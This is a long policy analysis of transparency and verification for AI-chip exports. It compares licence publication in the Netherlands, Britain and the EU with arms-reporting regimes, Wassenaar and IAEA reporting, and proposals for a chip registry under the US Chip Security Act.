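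Congress also has a strong claim to be involved. The Constitution gives it the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president's licensing powers over chips come mainly from a law that Congress passed in 2018. Issa raised the more practical objection that "Congress is not a good regulator". Members who had to judge dozens of individual sales might favour companies in their districts or oppose a harmless sale because it looked bad on television. The bill reduces this risk by leaving the decision with Commerce unless Congress passes a law in time.

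### Leaks and expertise

Every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Legislators may also have more reason to leak than the officials who made the decision, especially before an election. With Democrats taking control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 under a Republican president, officials may worry more about handing over embarrassing files.

The senior Democrats on the two committees could already demand those files, so the new majorities matter more for publishing them lawfully than for seeing them. The November 2026 release came from a Republican chair and embarrassed a Republican administration, so disputes over chip licences don't always follow party lines. A committee could make leaks easier to trace by letting members read the files in a secure room and logging who reads them.

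Few legislators could tell from a specification whether a chip would help design weapons. Even BIS lacks specialists. According to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, a bill introduced in January 2026 would let the agency appoint 25 technical experts at competitive pay. A committee with a few staff couldn't repeat BIS's analysis within 30 days.

The June text would give the committees Commerce's analysis and, in some cases, a separate assessment by the Director of National Intelligence, so staff could look for disagreements between the two. Staff could also check a buyer's name against the Pentagon's list in minutes. For harder questions, a committee could ask the Government Accountability Office, which can see licence records, although a proper audit would take much longer than a month.

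### When members know but can't say

If a member finds a worrying licence in the files and the committee's majority won't publish the details, the member may have to stay silent while the sale goes ahead. Voters might even assume that Congress had seen the licence and found nothing wrong.

The June text might partly solve this problem through its rules for joint resolutions. A resolution could name the buyer and give the number and type of chips, but it couldn't include any other licensing information. Congress publishes resolutions when members introduce them, so one member might be able to make those details public without winning a committee vote. The price, the conditions and the security analysis would stay confidential.

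The clause might not work this way. The text doesn't expressly override the confidentiality rule in section 1761(h), and a committee's leaders might insist on a vote before anyone named a buyer. If members could name buyers freely, exporters would have to expect that any proposed sale to China might become public within 30 days, before they had shipped any chips.

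## The case for publishing licences, as some states do for arms and dual-use goods

Supporters of publication want anyone to be able to look up a licence, preferably with the seller's and buyer's names. A legislator who found a worrying sale could then discuss it publicly. Supporters also argue that a licensing office and a few committee staff can't recognise every front company. A reporter in Kuala Lumpur might know that the buyer's address is an empty office, and another government might already have refused to supply the same buyer.

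Some governments already publish information about exports of arms and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). The Netherlands is a useful case because it publishes a lot and is home to ASML, whose machines print the circuits on most advanced chips.

Dutch journalists have caught the government failing to tell parliament about export licences. Since 2012 the government has promised to notify parliament within two weeks when it licenses the export of complete military systems worth more than €2 million to countries outside the EU, NATO and a few similar partners. In November 2024 the news site Follow the Money reported that parliament should have received letters about certain licences. The trade minister wrote to parliament about them three weeks later, according to the foreign ministry's annual report on export controls, *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024*.

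The site's later articles also led to questions in parliament. The Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, published the government's answers about a July 2025 article on Dutch military sales to "dubious regimes". In March 2026 the site reported that officials had licensed arms for the United Arab Emirates when the policy was normally to refuse such licences. The Tweede Kamer records that members asked why officials had made those decisions and whether there had been other breaches.

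These cases support the claim that outsiders find things officials miss or don't volunteer. They are weaker evidence for publishing names, because reporters can also work from leaked documents and freedom of information requests. They also concern the government's own conduct, whereas the main worry with AI chips is that a buyer will deceive the government.

### Dutch, British and EU licence data

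The Dutch foreign ministry publishes a list of dual-use licences that gives details such as the type of goods, the destination and the value, but doesn't name the exporter. The list is supposed to be monthly, and on 5 August 2025 it ran to the end of June, according to answers from the ministry that the Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025) published. But in a January 2026 debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2026), the opposition MP Kröger noted that the ministry had updated the lists after months of delay.

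The letters about large arms sales come sooner and give more detail, but they can also omit the exporter's name. *Afgifte vergunningen voor export militair materieel naar Oekraïne* (2026), a letter from the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken about two licences for Ukraine worth €17.2 million, identifies the exporter only as "a Dutch company".

Britain publishes licensing statistics every quarter, usually a few months after the quarter ends. For each destination, they give the number of licences that officials issued, refused or revoked, with short descriptions of the goods. They also give a value for each standard licence, which covers a set quantity for a named recipient. This value is the most a company may ship under the licence. The statistics generally give no value for open licences, which allow repeated shipments, and they don't include the names of exporters or end users.

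The European Commission's annual report *on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) combines data from EU member states. It groups more than 1,800 controlled items into 52 types and gives totals by type, destination and kind of licence. Member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade in 2024 and refused 487 applications worth €0.2 billion.

| | Dutch monthly list | British quarterly statistics | EU annual report |
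|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Single licences | Licences grouped by destination | Totals for the EU, with data by member state in a separate document |
| Main fields | Goods, destination, value | Destination, kind of licence, decision, description of goods, value of standard licences | Type of item, destination, kind of licence, number, value, refusals |
| Names of exporters and end users | No | No | No |
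| Delay | About five weeks in mid-2025, then several months | A few months | About 18 months |
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Omits machines controlled only by Dutch rules | Describes goods by control category, so an AI chip may be hard to pick out | Gives chipmaking equipment its own type, with no headline figure for AI chips |

None of these publications names the companies involved, so publishing names would go beyond current Dutch, British and EU practice. The EU report came out on 25 June 2026 with figures only up to the end of 2024, which is slow for a market in which a chip can be two generations old within a few years. The first report under the current regulation, the European Commission's report *on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), was even slower, coming out in January 2025 with licensing data for 2022.

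### When one licence covers many countries

Even the Dutch list of single licences has a large gap, because some licences cover many shipments to many places. The Dutch annual report divides the 2024 dual-use licences as follows:

| Kind of licence | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, for one transaction outside the EU | 611 | €352 million |
| Global, for many transactions outside the EU | 186 | €32,776 million |
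| Within the EU | 53 | €1,144 million |
| Ad hoc, for goods not on a control list | 5 | €7 million |
| Total | 855 | €34,280 million |

The ministry can't divide the value of a global licence by destination, so its map of licensed exports shows only individual licences, which account for about 1% of the total value.

Global licences also account for €36.5 billion, or 47%, of the value the EU report covers, and the Commission does not break that sum down precisely by item or destination. If the two reports count in the same way, Dutch licences accounted for about nine tenths of it. Much of this was probably for ASML's equipment, since its most advanced machines need a licence under EU rules and the three largest destinations for actual Dutch dual-use exports were South Korea, the United States and Taiwan, where the leading chipmakers have factories.

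Some global licences don't name an end user. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that in such cases the exporter takes over part of the checking, under a compliance programme that meets official requirements, and that the licence excludes military users. In October 2025, 41 companies held 55 global licences for China. Publishing those licences wouldn't reveal the final customers, because the government doesn't have their names when it issues the licences. To learn who the customers are, the public would need a report from the exporter after each shipment.

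The Dutch government publishes figures for actual exports by destination, including those under global licences, but only once a year. The figures are detailed enough for readers to spot errors. The annual report values one refused global licence at €95 million but gives a total of €14 million for all 13 refusals. The €95 million is presumably a misprint for €5 million.

### Why most ASML sales to China are missing

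In January 2025, Reuters' *Dutch government excludes most ASML sales to China* (2025) revealed that the Dutch government had left billions of euros of ASML's sales to China out of its published data. The government made that decision in September 2023, when the Netherlands, under American pressure, introduced its own licence requirement for some of ASML's machines.

The exclusion legally depends on which control list a machine is on. ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), are on the EU's list, so the Dutch government must disclose licences for them. The excluded machines, which are older but still valuable and use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), are on a separate Dutch list. The ministry told Reuters that the EU's disclosure duty doesn't cover the Dutch list, and that figures for it would be "easily traced back to specific companies" and reveal sensitive business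 data.

The ministry is right that removing ASML's name from a licence for DUV machines would not hide the company's identity, just as removing Nvidia's name would not hide who made the H200s. But the same is true of EUV machines, which only ASML makes. The government discloses those licences because EU law requires it, presumably without serious harm to ASML. It therefore withholds the DUV licences more because the reporting duty doesn't cover them than because disclosure would be especially damaging commercially.

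The Dutch government's report for 2023 put dual-use exports to China at €253 million, which made China the sixth-largest destination. Reuters calculated that China would have ranked first if the report had included the missing sales. The report for 2024 again ranks China sixth, at €250 million, while ASML's accounts show more than $7 billion of sales there that year. Some of ASML's machines needed no licence, so the difference between the two figures doesn't equal the value of the missing licences. ASML doesn't break down its sales in each region by type of machine, so readers can't use its accounts to judge how sophisticated China's chips could become.

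Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that monitors arms exports, told Reuters that disclosure rules exist because accurate assessments of other states' military capabilities prevent conflict. His argument applies to other governments as well as the Dutch public. Governments that can't see how many advanced machines China has bought may assume the worst and spend accordingly.

The government has since acknowledged the gap, though not prominently, in a chapter of the annual report for 2024 that begins by describing the Netherlands as an international leader in transparency. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken wrote there that its two national rules, on chipmaking equipment and on certain other new technologies, have no reporting duty like the EU's. Yet in August 2025 the ministry told Nieuwsuur that its monthly dual-use list was complete, including for China. Both statements could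 be true only if "complete" referred just to licences under the EU regulation, which the programme's viewers were unlikely to guess.

The ministry told Nieuwsuur that it had granted 740 dual-use licences for China in the five years to October 2025. That figure also included Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so it didn't separate China, which the licensing rules are largely meant to restrict, from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The ministry wouldn't say how many applications it had refused.

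According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), from September 2024 the company had to apply to the Dutch government, instead of the American one, for licences to ship two of its DUV models. US law kept the earlier applications confidential, and the published Dutch data also omits the new ones, which fall under the Dutch national list.

The Dutch government wouldn't need to collect much more information to publish these licences. Its second national rule took effect in December 2024 and covers certain chip, quantum and 3D-printing technologies. Each application under that rule must give the names and addresses of the exporter, recipient and end user, according to the official gazette (Staatscourant, 2024).

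The EU's totals also don't show whether the missing machines are included. The European Commission counts licences under national control measures as individual licences, so Dutch licences for DUV machines could be there. China was the largest destination for individual licences in 2024, at €9.6 billion. But chipmaking equipment wasn't among the five largest types of goods under individual licences, so it must have been worth less than the fifth-largest type, which came to €2.1 billion. National-list machines could also be in the category for other and non-listed items, which was worth €3.2 billion.

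Some of this may change. In 2025 the EU added certain advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to its common list, where the reporting duty applies. The European Commission is also evaluating the whole regulation, and its *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) announced a public consultation for July 2026.

Under the regulation, the Commission already reports separately on exports of surveillance equipment, because governments can use it against their own people. Member states received 320 applications to export such equipment in 2024, including 233 for systems that intercept telecommunications, and refused 13. The EU could report on AI chips in the same way without publishing anything about a particular company.

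### The UN Register and the Arms Trade Treaty

Governments have more experience of reporting on arms. The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had drawn attention to how many weapons Iraq had been able to import. Each year it asks states to report their exports and imports of seven kinds of major weapon:

- battle tanks
- armoured combat vehicles
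- large-calibre artillery
- combat aircraft, including armed drones
- attack helicopters
- warships
- missiles and their launchers

A state names the other country involved and gives the number of items, and may add a description and comments. It may also report small arms, its existing stocks and what it bought from its own manufacturers. The entries don't include prices, but they cover transfers that took place, so they avoid the main weakness of licence data.

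Reporting to the register is voluntary. More than 100 states reported each year around 2000, but far fewer have in most recent years. A state that imported no tanks is supposed to submit a "nil" report, but many don't, so outsiders can't always tell whether a state had nothing to report or chose not to report.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in December 2014, requires its members to report by 31 May each year their authorised or actual exports and imports of weapons in the register's seven categories and of small arms. Members may leave out commercially sensitive information or anything that affects national security. More than 110 states have joined, but the United States and Russia have not.

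The treaty's legal duty to report has not guaranteed publication. In recent years about a third or more of the members that owed a report have not submitted one. Members can also restrict their reports to the treaty secretariat and other members. Almost every report for 2015 was public, but by the early 2020s roughly a third were restricted.

When both sides of a sale publish reports, outsiders can compare them. If Poland reports importing 20 armoured vehicles from South Korea but South Korea reports exporting 12, the difference needs explaining. Researchers have found such mismatches since the early years of the UN Register, and the causes are often innocent. The exporter may count the vehicles when they leave in December and the importer when they arrive in January. One state may count a vehicle as armoured while the other doesn't. Under the treaty, one member can also report licences while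 its trading partner reports deliveries.

The total value of arms export licences depends heavily on which licences a state counts. EU member states reported licences worth €298.6 billion in 2023, including €235.7 billion from France. Since 2014 France has included licences for potential orders, so its figure probably far exceeds the value of its actual contracts. The Dutch share of the EU total was 0.6%, but it rises to 2.8% if France is excluded. A chip register that mixed licence figures like France's with delivery figures could not be used to compare countries.

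Neither the register nor the treaty's reports cover AI chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group with 42 members, does cover dual-use goods, but its members exchange information confidentially.

### How the Transparency Barometer scores states

The Small Arms Survey, a research organisation in Geneva, compares governments' openness about exports of small arms such as rifles and pistols. Its Transparency Barometer gives each major exporter up to 25 points on the basis of its national reports, its submissions to international bodies and its customs data. In recent editions the points have been divided as follows:

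| What the Barometer assesses | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| How comprehensive the information is | 6.5 |
| Clarity | 5 |
| Deliveries | 4 |
| Licences granted | 4 |
| Licences refused | 2 |
| Access and consistency | 2 |
| Timeliness | 1.5 |

The Netherlands came fourth in the 2022 edition, behind Switzerland, Britain and Romania. In June 2025 the Dutch government still cited this as the most recent ranking. The score concerns small arms, so the country could do very well while leaving out billions of euros of chipmaking machines.

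A similar barometer for chips would need to give timeliness more weight. Timeliness earns only 1.5 points, so a state could publish two years late and still score highly. That may be tolerable for rifles, which last for decades, but an AI chip can lose much of its importance in two years. The equal weights for licences and deliveries would suit chips well, because a government that published only approvals would lose points for omitting completed sales.

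### What China publishes

China buys more AI chips than it exports, but Chinese companies sell their own chips abroad, and the government controls exports of other technology and materials. The Ministry of Commerce publishes its export control laws, its lists of controlled goods and the names of some foreign companies that it restricts. It doesn't regularly publish licences or detailed licence totals. After new controls on rare earths disrupted factories abroad in 2025, the ministry said it had approved some licence applications but didn't say how many.

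Chinese customs data are more useful because they give monthly quantities and values by product and country. They let outsiders watch exports of rare-earth magnets fall and then recover in 2025. But the product categories are too broad for tracking AI chips. The main category for processors also includes cheap controllers for cars and washing machines, so outsiders could not identify a shipment of Huawei AI chips to Malaysia within the total.

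The Chinese government publishes a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Since 2020 it has included some recommendation algorithms, which became important when the United States pressed for the sale of TikTok. Companies can use the catalogue to check whether they need to apply, but it doesn't list who has applied or what officials decided.

China has been somewhat more open about conventional arms. It joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020 and reports to the UN Register, although it stopped reporting for about a decade from the late 1990s to protest American entries on arms for Taiwan. A chip register with several member states could have the same problem. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a "country of origin" column might be enough to keep China from joining.

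Because China is secretive, American officials can argue that if only the US published its licences, Beijing would learn about US sales and give nothing in return. This argument applies mainly to sales outside China, since Chinese buyers already know what they have ordered.

### How far chips fit the arms model

At first sight, AI chips are poorly suited to the kind of disclosure some states make about arms. Most major weapons go to governments, in quantities small enough to list easily, and other governments can often see them later in satellite images or at parades. AI chips go mainly to companies that compete with one another. BIS has approved hundreds of thousands of them for China alone, and they are hidden from view once installed in servers.

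A register of licences would contain one entry for each licence, not each chip. The four main Chinese buyers account for almost a third of the approved chips, so even a large trade could produce a fairly short list. The list would be longer if the register followed chips through resellers and smaller buyers. Small arms are also traded in large quantities, sold by private dealers and often diverted, yet several states publish their licences for them.

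The number of items is also less informative for chips than for tanks. On BIS's measure of computing power, 10,000 H200s score about 160 million and 10,000 MI325Xs about 209 million. If a register omitted computing power, a country that bought the same amount of it in fewer, better chips would appear to be buying less.

Unlike an arms register, a chip register would need a column for chips that people rent and use remotely from another country. A register of imports and exports would also miss home production, which matters for a country like China. The UN Register deals with this by inviting states to report purchases from their own manufacturers.

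Publishing licences, as some states do for arms, works best for large direct sales by a few companies. This would let people see who was buying and ask whether those buyers had military links. The public would learn much less about where the chips went later or who rented them.

### What a public chip register would contain

BIS already has most of the information for a basic register. It would need the following fields:

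| Field | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|
| Permanent licence number | Follow later changes without counting the same sale twice |
| Exporter, buyer, end user and their ultimate parent companies | Check for military links and front companies |
| Resellers and installers | See who else will handle the chips |
| Chip model, quantity and total computing power | Compare sales of different chips |
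| Country where the chips will operate | Compare the entry with import records |
| Whether the end user will rent out the chips | Know when remote users may matter |
| Value, in a broad band | Judge the size of a sale without learning the price |
| Decision, date and expiry | See refusals and reductions as well as approvals |
| Main conditions | Ask whether the buyer is complying |
| Quantity shipped so far, updated every quarter | Separate permission from actual trade |

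The last field would keep readers from mistaking an approval for a shipment, especially if BIS revoked a licence after only some of the chips had shipped.

BIS could publish only orders at or above the threshold in its November 2026 rule, roughly 750 H200s. To stop exporters from splitting a large order, it would have to add together all sales to the same parent company over a year. The Dutch threshold for weapons, €2 million, would be much lower. At $25,000 a chip, an order of fewer than 100 chips would reach it.

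If BIS published an approval within two weeks, as the Dutch government does for large arms sales, the public could object before most of the chips had shipped, but competitors could also see the order while they could still act on it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the buyer, chip model and quantity promptly and hold back the value band until the licence expired. BIS could permanently withhold exact addresses. Since 2023, the Dutch government has similarly published an overview of the military aid it has delivered to Ukraine and given parliament a confidential annex.

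BIS would also need to delay entries that might expose an investigation. It should publish how many entries are missing and how many chips they cover in total, so that readers know how incomplete the register is. The Dutch monthly list would have been much less misleading if it had included one such line for the ASML machines.

A register of licences alone would miss sales made under exemptions, including those to American cloud companies. BIS could add some of these sales from the monthly reports that the November rule requires for five countries. The Commerce Secretary could already release a first version under the national-interest exception, but Congress would have to amend section 1761(h) so that publication didn't depend on each Secretary's view.

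## The case for a shared registry between states

Anyone could read a public chip register, but readers would have to trust the government that compiled it. Some researchers think the most important audience is other governments. A rival government has little reason to believe figures it can't check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. A state that planned to break the agreement would presumably also publish false chip figures.

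Scher and Thiergart would start by tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect, especially if developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory. A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip, with an update at each transfer.

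### What Wassenaar members tell each other

Governments already exchange some export records in confidence. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group founded in 1996, report certain sales and refusals to one another. From these reports, a government can learn that another member has already turned down the same buyer.

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding rules, members report refusals to export ordinary dual-use goods as totals, twice a year. For a shorter list of sensitive items, they report each refusal individually, but sales only as totals. In 1998 the United States began requiring exporters to report every six months on sensitive items they sent to non-members under licence exceptions, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS). Those reports covered sales that ordinary licence totals leave out.

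The exchange has several limits. Members report only sales to countries outside the group, according to a copy of the rules published by EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank. An American company's sale to Japan, a member, therefore needs no notice. China, Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states aren't members, so they don't receive notices about their own purchases. One member's refusal doesn't oblige the others to refuse, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) describes the regime as voluntary.

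The Wassenaar Arrangement has a small secretariat in Vienna and no inspectors. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them, including Russia, can block additions to the list of controlled goods. The United States introduced its main AI chip control on its own, and the arrangement's reporting rules don't automatically cover those chips. The biggest problem for verification is that only the seller's government reports. The buyer's government is outside the group and supplies no figure to compare with the seller's.

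### What states tell the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, can get reports on a sale from both the exporting and importing states. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, which extends their basic inspection agreement with the agency. These states report exports of certain nuclear equipment and materials every quarter, and imports if the agency asks (Goodman and Stern 2023, *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*).

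The version for EU states, in Lexaris' *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, requires each entry to give the item, the quantity and where the buyer intends to use it. Reports are due within 60 days of the end of the quarter, according to the US Department of Energy (2021). A state with no exports must report that it had none, which avoids the uncertainty in the UN's voluntary arms register about whether a missing report means there were no exports.

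If Country A reports exporting 50 specialised pumps to Country B, the IAEA can ask B for its import record. If B reports 40, the agency can ask for an explanation and seek access to the site. Its inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there.

As part of this system, exporters already send quarterly reports to BIS under *§ 110.54 Reporting requirements*, a rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). BIS, which also licenses AI chip exports, therefore has experience collecting company data for an international agency.

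Nuclear reporting also has gaps. In the early 2020s, 44 countries had a basic inspection agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. For these countries, the IAEA could conclude only that the material they had declared was still in peaceful use, not that they had declared everything.

States with nuclear weapons report less than states without them. The British protocol, published by the UK government (2018), covers some activities only when they involve a country without nuclear weapons. If an agreement on chips copied this arrangement, the countries with the most chips would have the lightest reporting duties.

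### How a chip registry would work

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies track advanced chips from the factory to their destruction. Chip manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. He thinks a basic registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC (the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their reports would cover much of the market but miss the small resellers through which smugglers often obtain chips.

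A full registry would work in five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identifier and enters it in the registry. Advanced AI chips already contain a secret key that lets a working chip prove which chip it is. This is harder to forge than a serial number on a label.
2. Whenever someone sells or moves the chip, the seller or owner reports the identifier, buyer, destination and date.
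3. The buyer separately reports which chips arrived, and the registry compares the two reports.
4. Inspectors visit some sites at short notice and ask to see particular chips.
5. When a chip fails for good, its owner reports this and hands it over or destroys it under supervision. The registry then marks it as retired.

In this invented example, a manufacturer in Country A sells 10,000 chips to a distributor in Country B, and some of the chips go on to Country C.

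| Transfer | Seller's report | Buyer's report | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer in A to distributor in B | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Distributor to a data centre in B | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Distributor to a reseller in C | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Reseller to a cloud company in C | 4,000 | 3,200 | 800 |

The three countries' trade figures match because the chips disappeared after entering Country C. The registry shows which 800 chips are missing and that the reseller had them last. If they were H200s, they would exceed the threshold for rented computing power in BIS's November rule.

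There may be an innocent explanation. A lorry might be late, or the cloud company might have reported only the first of two deliveries. If the reseller can't produce the chips, officials in all three countries can watch for the 800 identifiers. One may turn up when someone sends a chip for repair.

Comparing reports doesn't work if the reseller and the cloud company lie together. If both report 4,000 chips when 800 are gone, their records still match. Inspectors can check for this by choosing identifiers at random and asking to see those chips. With a fifth of the chips missing, 20 random checks would find at least one missing chip about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). If only 40 were missing, 20 checks would reveal it just 18% of the time, and inspectors would need to check nearly 300 chips to have a 95% chance.

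Without supervised retirement, a company could report smuggled chips as broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, whose operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the cloud company would retire about 18 of its 4,000 chips a year, so it would need to explain hundreds of retirements if it reported them.

### Who would hold the registry

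The proposals differ most over who keeps the records. The table includes the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, a US bill, from an amendment published by the House of Representatives.

| Proposal | Who holds the records | Who supplies them | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avellar and Grunewald | BIS | Exporters and owners, with re-exporters abroad where possible | BIS, and perhaps auditors it approves |
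| Chip Security Act | The Commerce Department, if it decides to keep a record | Companies that design, make, sell or guard exported chips | The department, and congressional committees under section 1761(h) |
| Belfield | The United States and its allies | Chip manufacturers, sellers and resellers | Presumably the participating governments |

BIS could set up a registry fastest, because it already has licence files and export declarations. But a registry that only American officials can read would do little to reassure other governments. If BIS accused Malaysia of losing 800 chips, Malaysia would need to see the entries to defend itself.

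An international agency could instead hold the records, compare them and tell members only about mismatches. States might accept this more readily if each kept its own register and sent the agency only the entries for chips that crossed a border. But the agency would then miss the theft in the example, since the reseller and the cloud company were in the same country.

Some plans would give the registry's operators more power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues to combine chip registries with built-in limits on how much computing a chip can do. Such limits could enforce an agreement directly, but governments would probably find them much harder to accept than record-keeping, because another country might control the licence that keeps their chips running.

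### Checking location, user and use

Since a registry can contain false reports, somebody has to check the chips and their users. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten ways to do this that they think BIS, exporters or approved auditors could introduce within about a year. The table groups similar methods.

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace documents for a sample of chips | Whether the papers agree on where the chips went | Staff time, though software could do much of the work | Forged papers and hidden ownership |
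| Visit the site | Whether the chips are there and working | High, because of staff and travel | Fake equipment and advance preparation |
| Inspect by live video | Whether the chips appear to be there | Lower than a visit | Staged scenes or AI-generated video |
| Ask for random chips back within 24–48 hours | Whether those chips were in the country | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
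| Measure how quickly a chip replies | Roughly where a working chip is | Under $1 million for chip software, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Network manipulation, and no view of chips in transit |
| Check buyers and audit those checks | Who owns or controls a buyer | Company staff, auditors and screening software | Incomplete data and complex ownership |
| Compare the declared use with the buyer's business | Whether the order makes sense | Auditors with local knowledge | Plausible front companies |
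| Audit rented computing power | How much each customer used | Access to cloud companies' logs and bills | Customers can divide work between providers |

Avellar and Grunewald consider site visits, random returns and reply times the most effective ways to detect violations. They base these ratings on judgement, not tests. They also assume that BIS can find people to run the checks. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would leave the agency short of resources. BIS also has no system yet for approving outside auditors.

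In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels in place of equipment that had already left for China, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list might have approved the site, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment works.

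The time a chip takes to reply to a trusted server limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply four milliseconds after sending a message, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres in total, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip might be far away or the network might be congested.

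This method works only if the reply comes from the right chip. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from somewhere else, which Scher and Thiergart regard as the main security problem. The method also can't find a chip that is switched off. Researchers have tested a simple version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

It is harder to verify what people use chips for. A cloud company can estimate a customer's total computing from four numbers:

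operations = peak operations per second × share of the peak used × seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days. If each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of its peak, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. That is a hundredth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the 2025 US control on model weights. For the November 2026 rule, auditors would instead need to know how many chips the customer rented at once. Auditors could not tell from either figure whether the customer was designing medicines or weapons, and some dangerous projects may not need much computing power.

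Software can sometimes distinguish AI training from other work by its power and network use. Ansari cites a test in which it was 95% accurate, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Counters inside the chips might do better, but they could take up to four years to develop and another four to become common enough to be useful. Ansari concludes that the methods most useful for verifying a treaty are also the furthest from ready.

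### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks compulsory for American AI chips abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Pressure for tighter controls grew in the autumn with the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.

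In early December, the bill and the AI OVERWATCH Act were awaiting the same votes on the annual defence bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

Under the June text, Commerce would have a year to require a way to verify that exported chips hadn't gone to a country of concern. It could choose site audits, statements from trusted companies that all their chips were accounted for, reply-time checks or something else. It could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions applied, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice.

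The Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current end user. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that this record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman, who has no legal background, also points out that "periodic" audits needn't be random and that the bill now gives Commerce a year, up from 180 days in the original version. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, checks may not be compulsory until December 2027.

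A reporting duty also weakened between March and June. The March text that Rehman quotes required Commerce to make companies report whenever a check couldn't rule out that a chip had gone to a country of concern. The June text only allowed Commerce to require these reports. Without them or the record of locations, the Act would create checks on individual chips but no registry. The final version may differ on these points.

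In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Rep. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

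On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track chips' locations for US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, at least for customers who cooperate. But other governments might not be able to see the results.

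### Objections to a registry

Governments may distrust a registry run by a single power, and the Chip Security Act gives them good reason to. The June text does not direct the Commerce Department to track chips inside the United States, so American officials could learn where Malaysia's chips were without Malaysian officials learning anything about American chips. Joint control would help only if the United States also registered its own chips.

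Governments may also fear that tracking software could let Washington switch their chips off. The June text neither directs Commerce to require a kill switch nor forbids one. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A registry could reduce this fear by relying on serial numbers and inspections, which don't give anyone control over a chip.

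Millions of AI chips were in use before any registry existed. Manufacturers could add reply-time checks to recent chips through a software update, but the owners would have to install it. Governments could also start by having owners declare their chips and inspectors count them. A state could hide chips by leaving them out of its first declaration, though factory sales records would help inspectors spot a large gap. The problem should shrink over time because, as Belfield notes, companies have to keep buying new chips to remain competitive.

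Data-centre owners worry about privacy. The more a registry proves about a site, the more a spy or an attacker may learn from it. Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. He suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check chips or racks at random. Reply-time checks may reveal only a chip's general location, and a registry needn't record customers' data or models. It would still show roughly how much computing power a company had, which some owners would prefer to hide.

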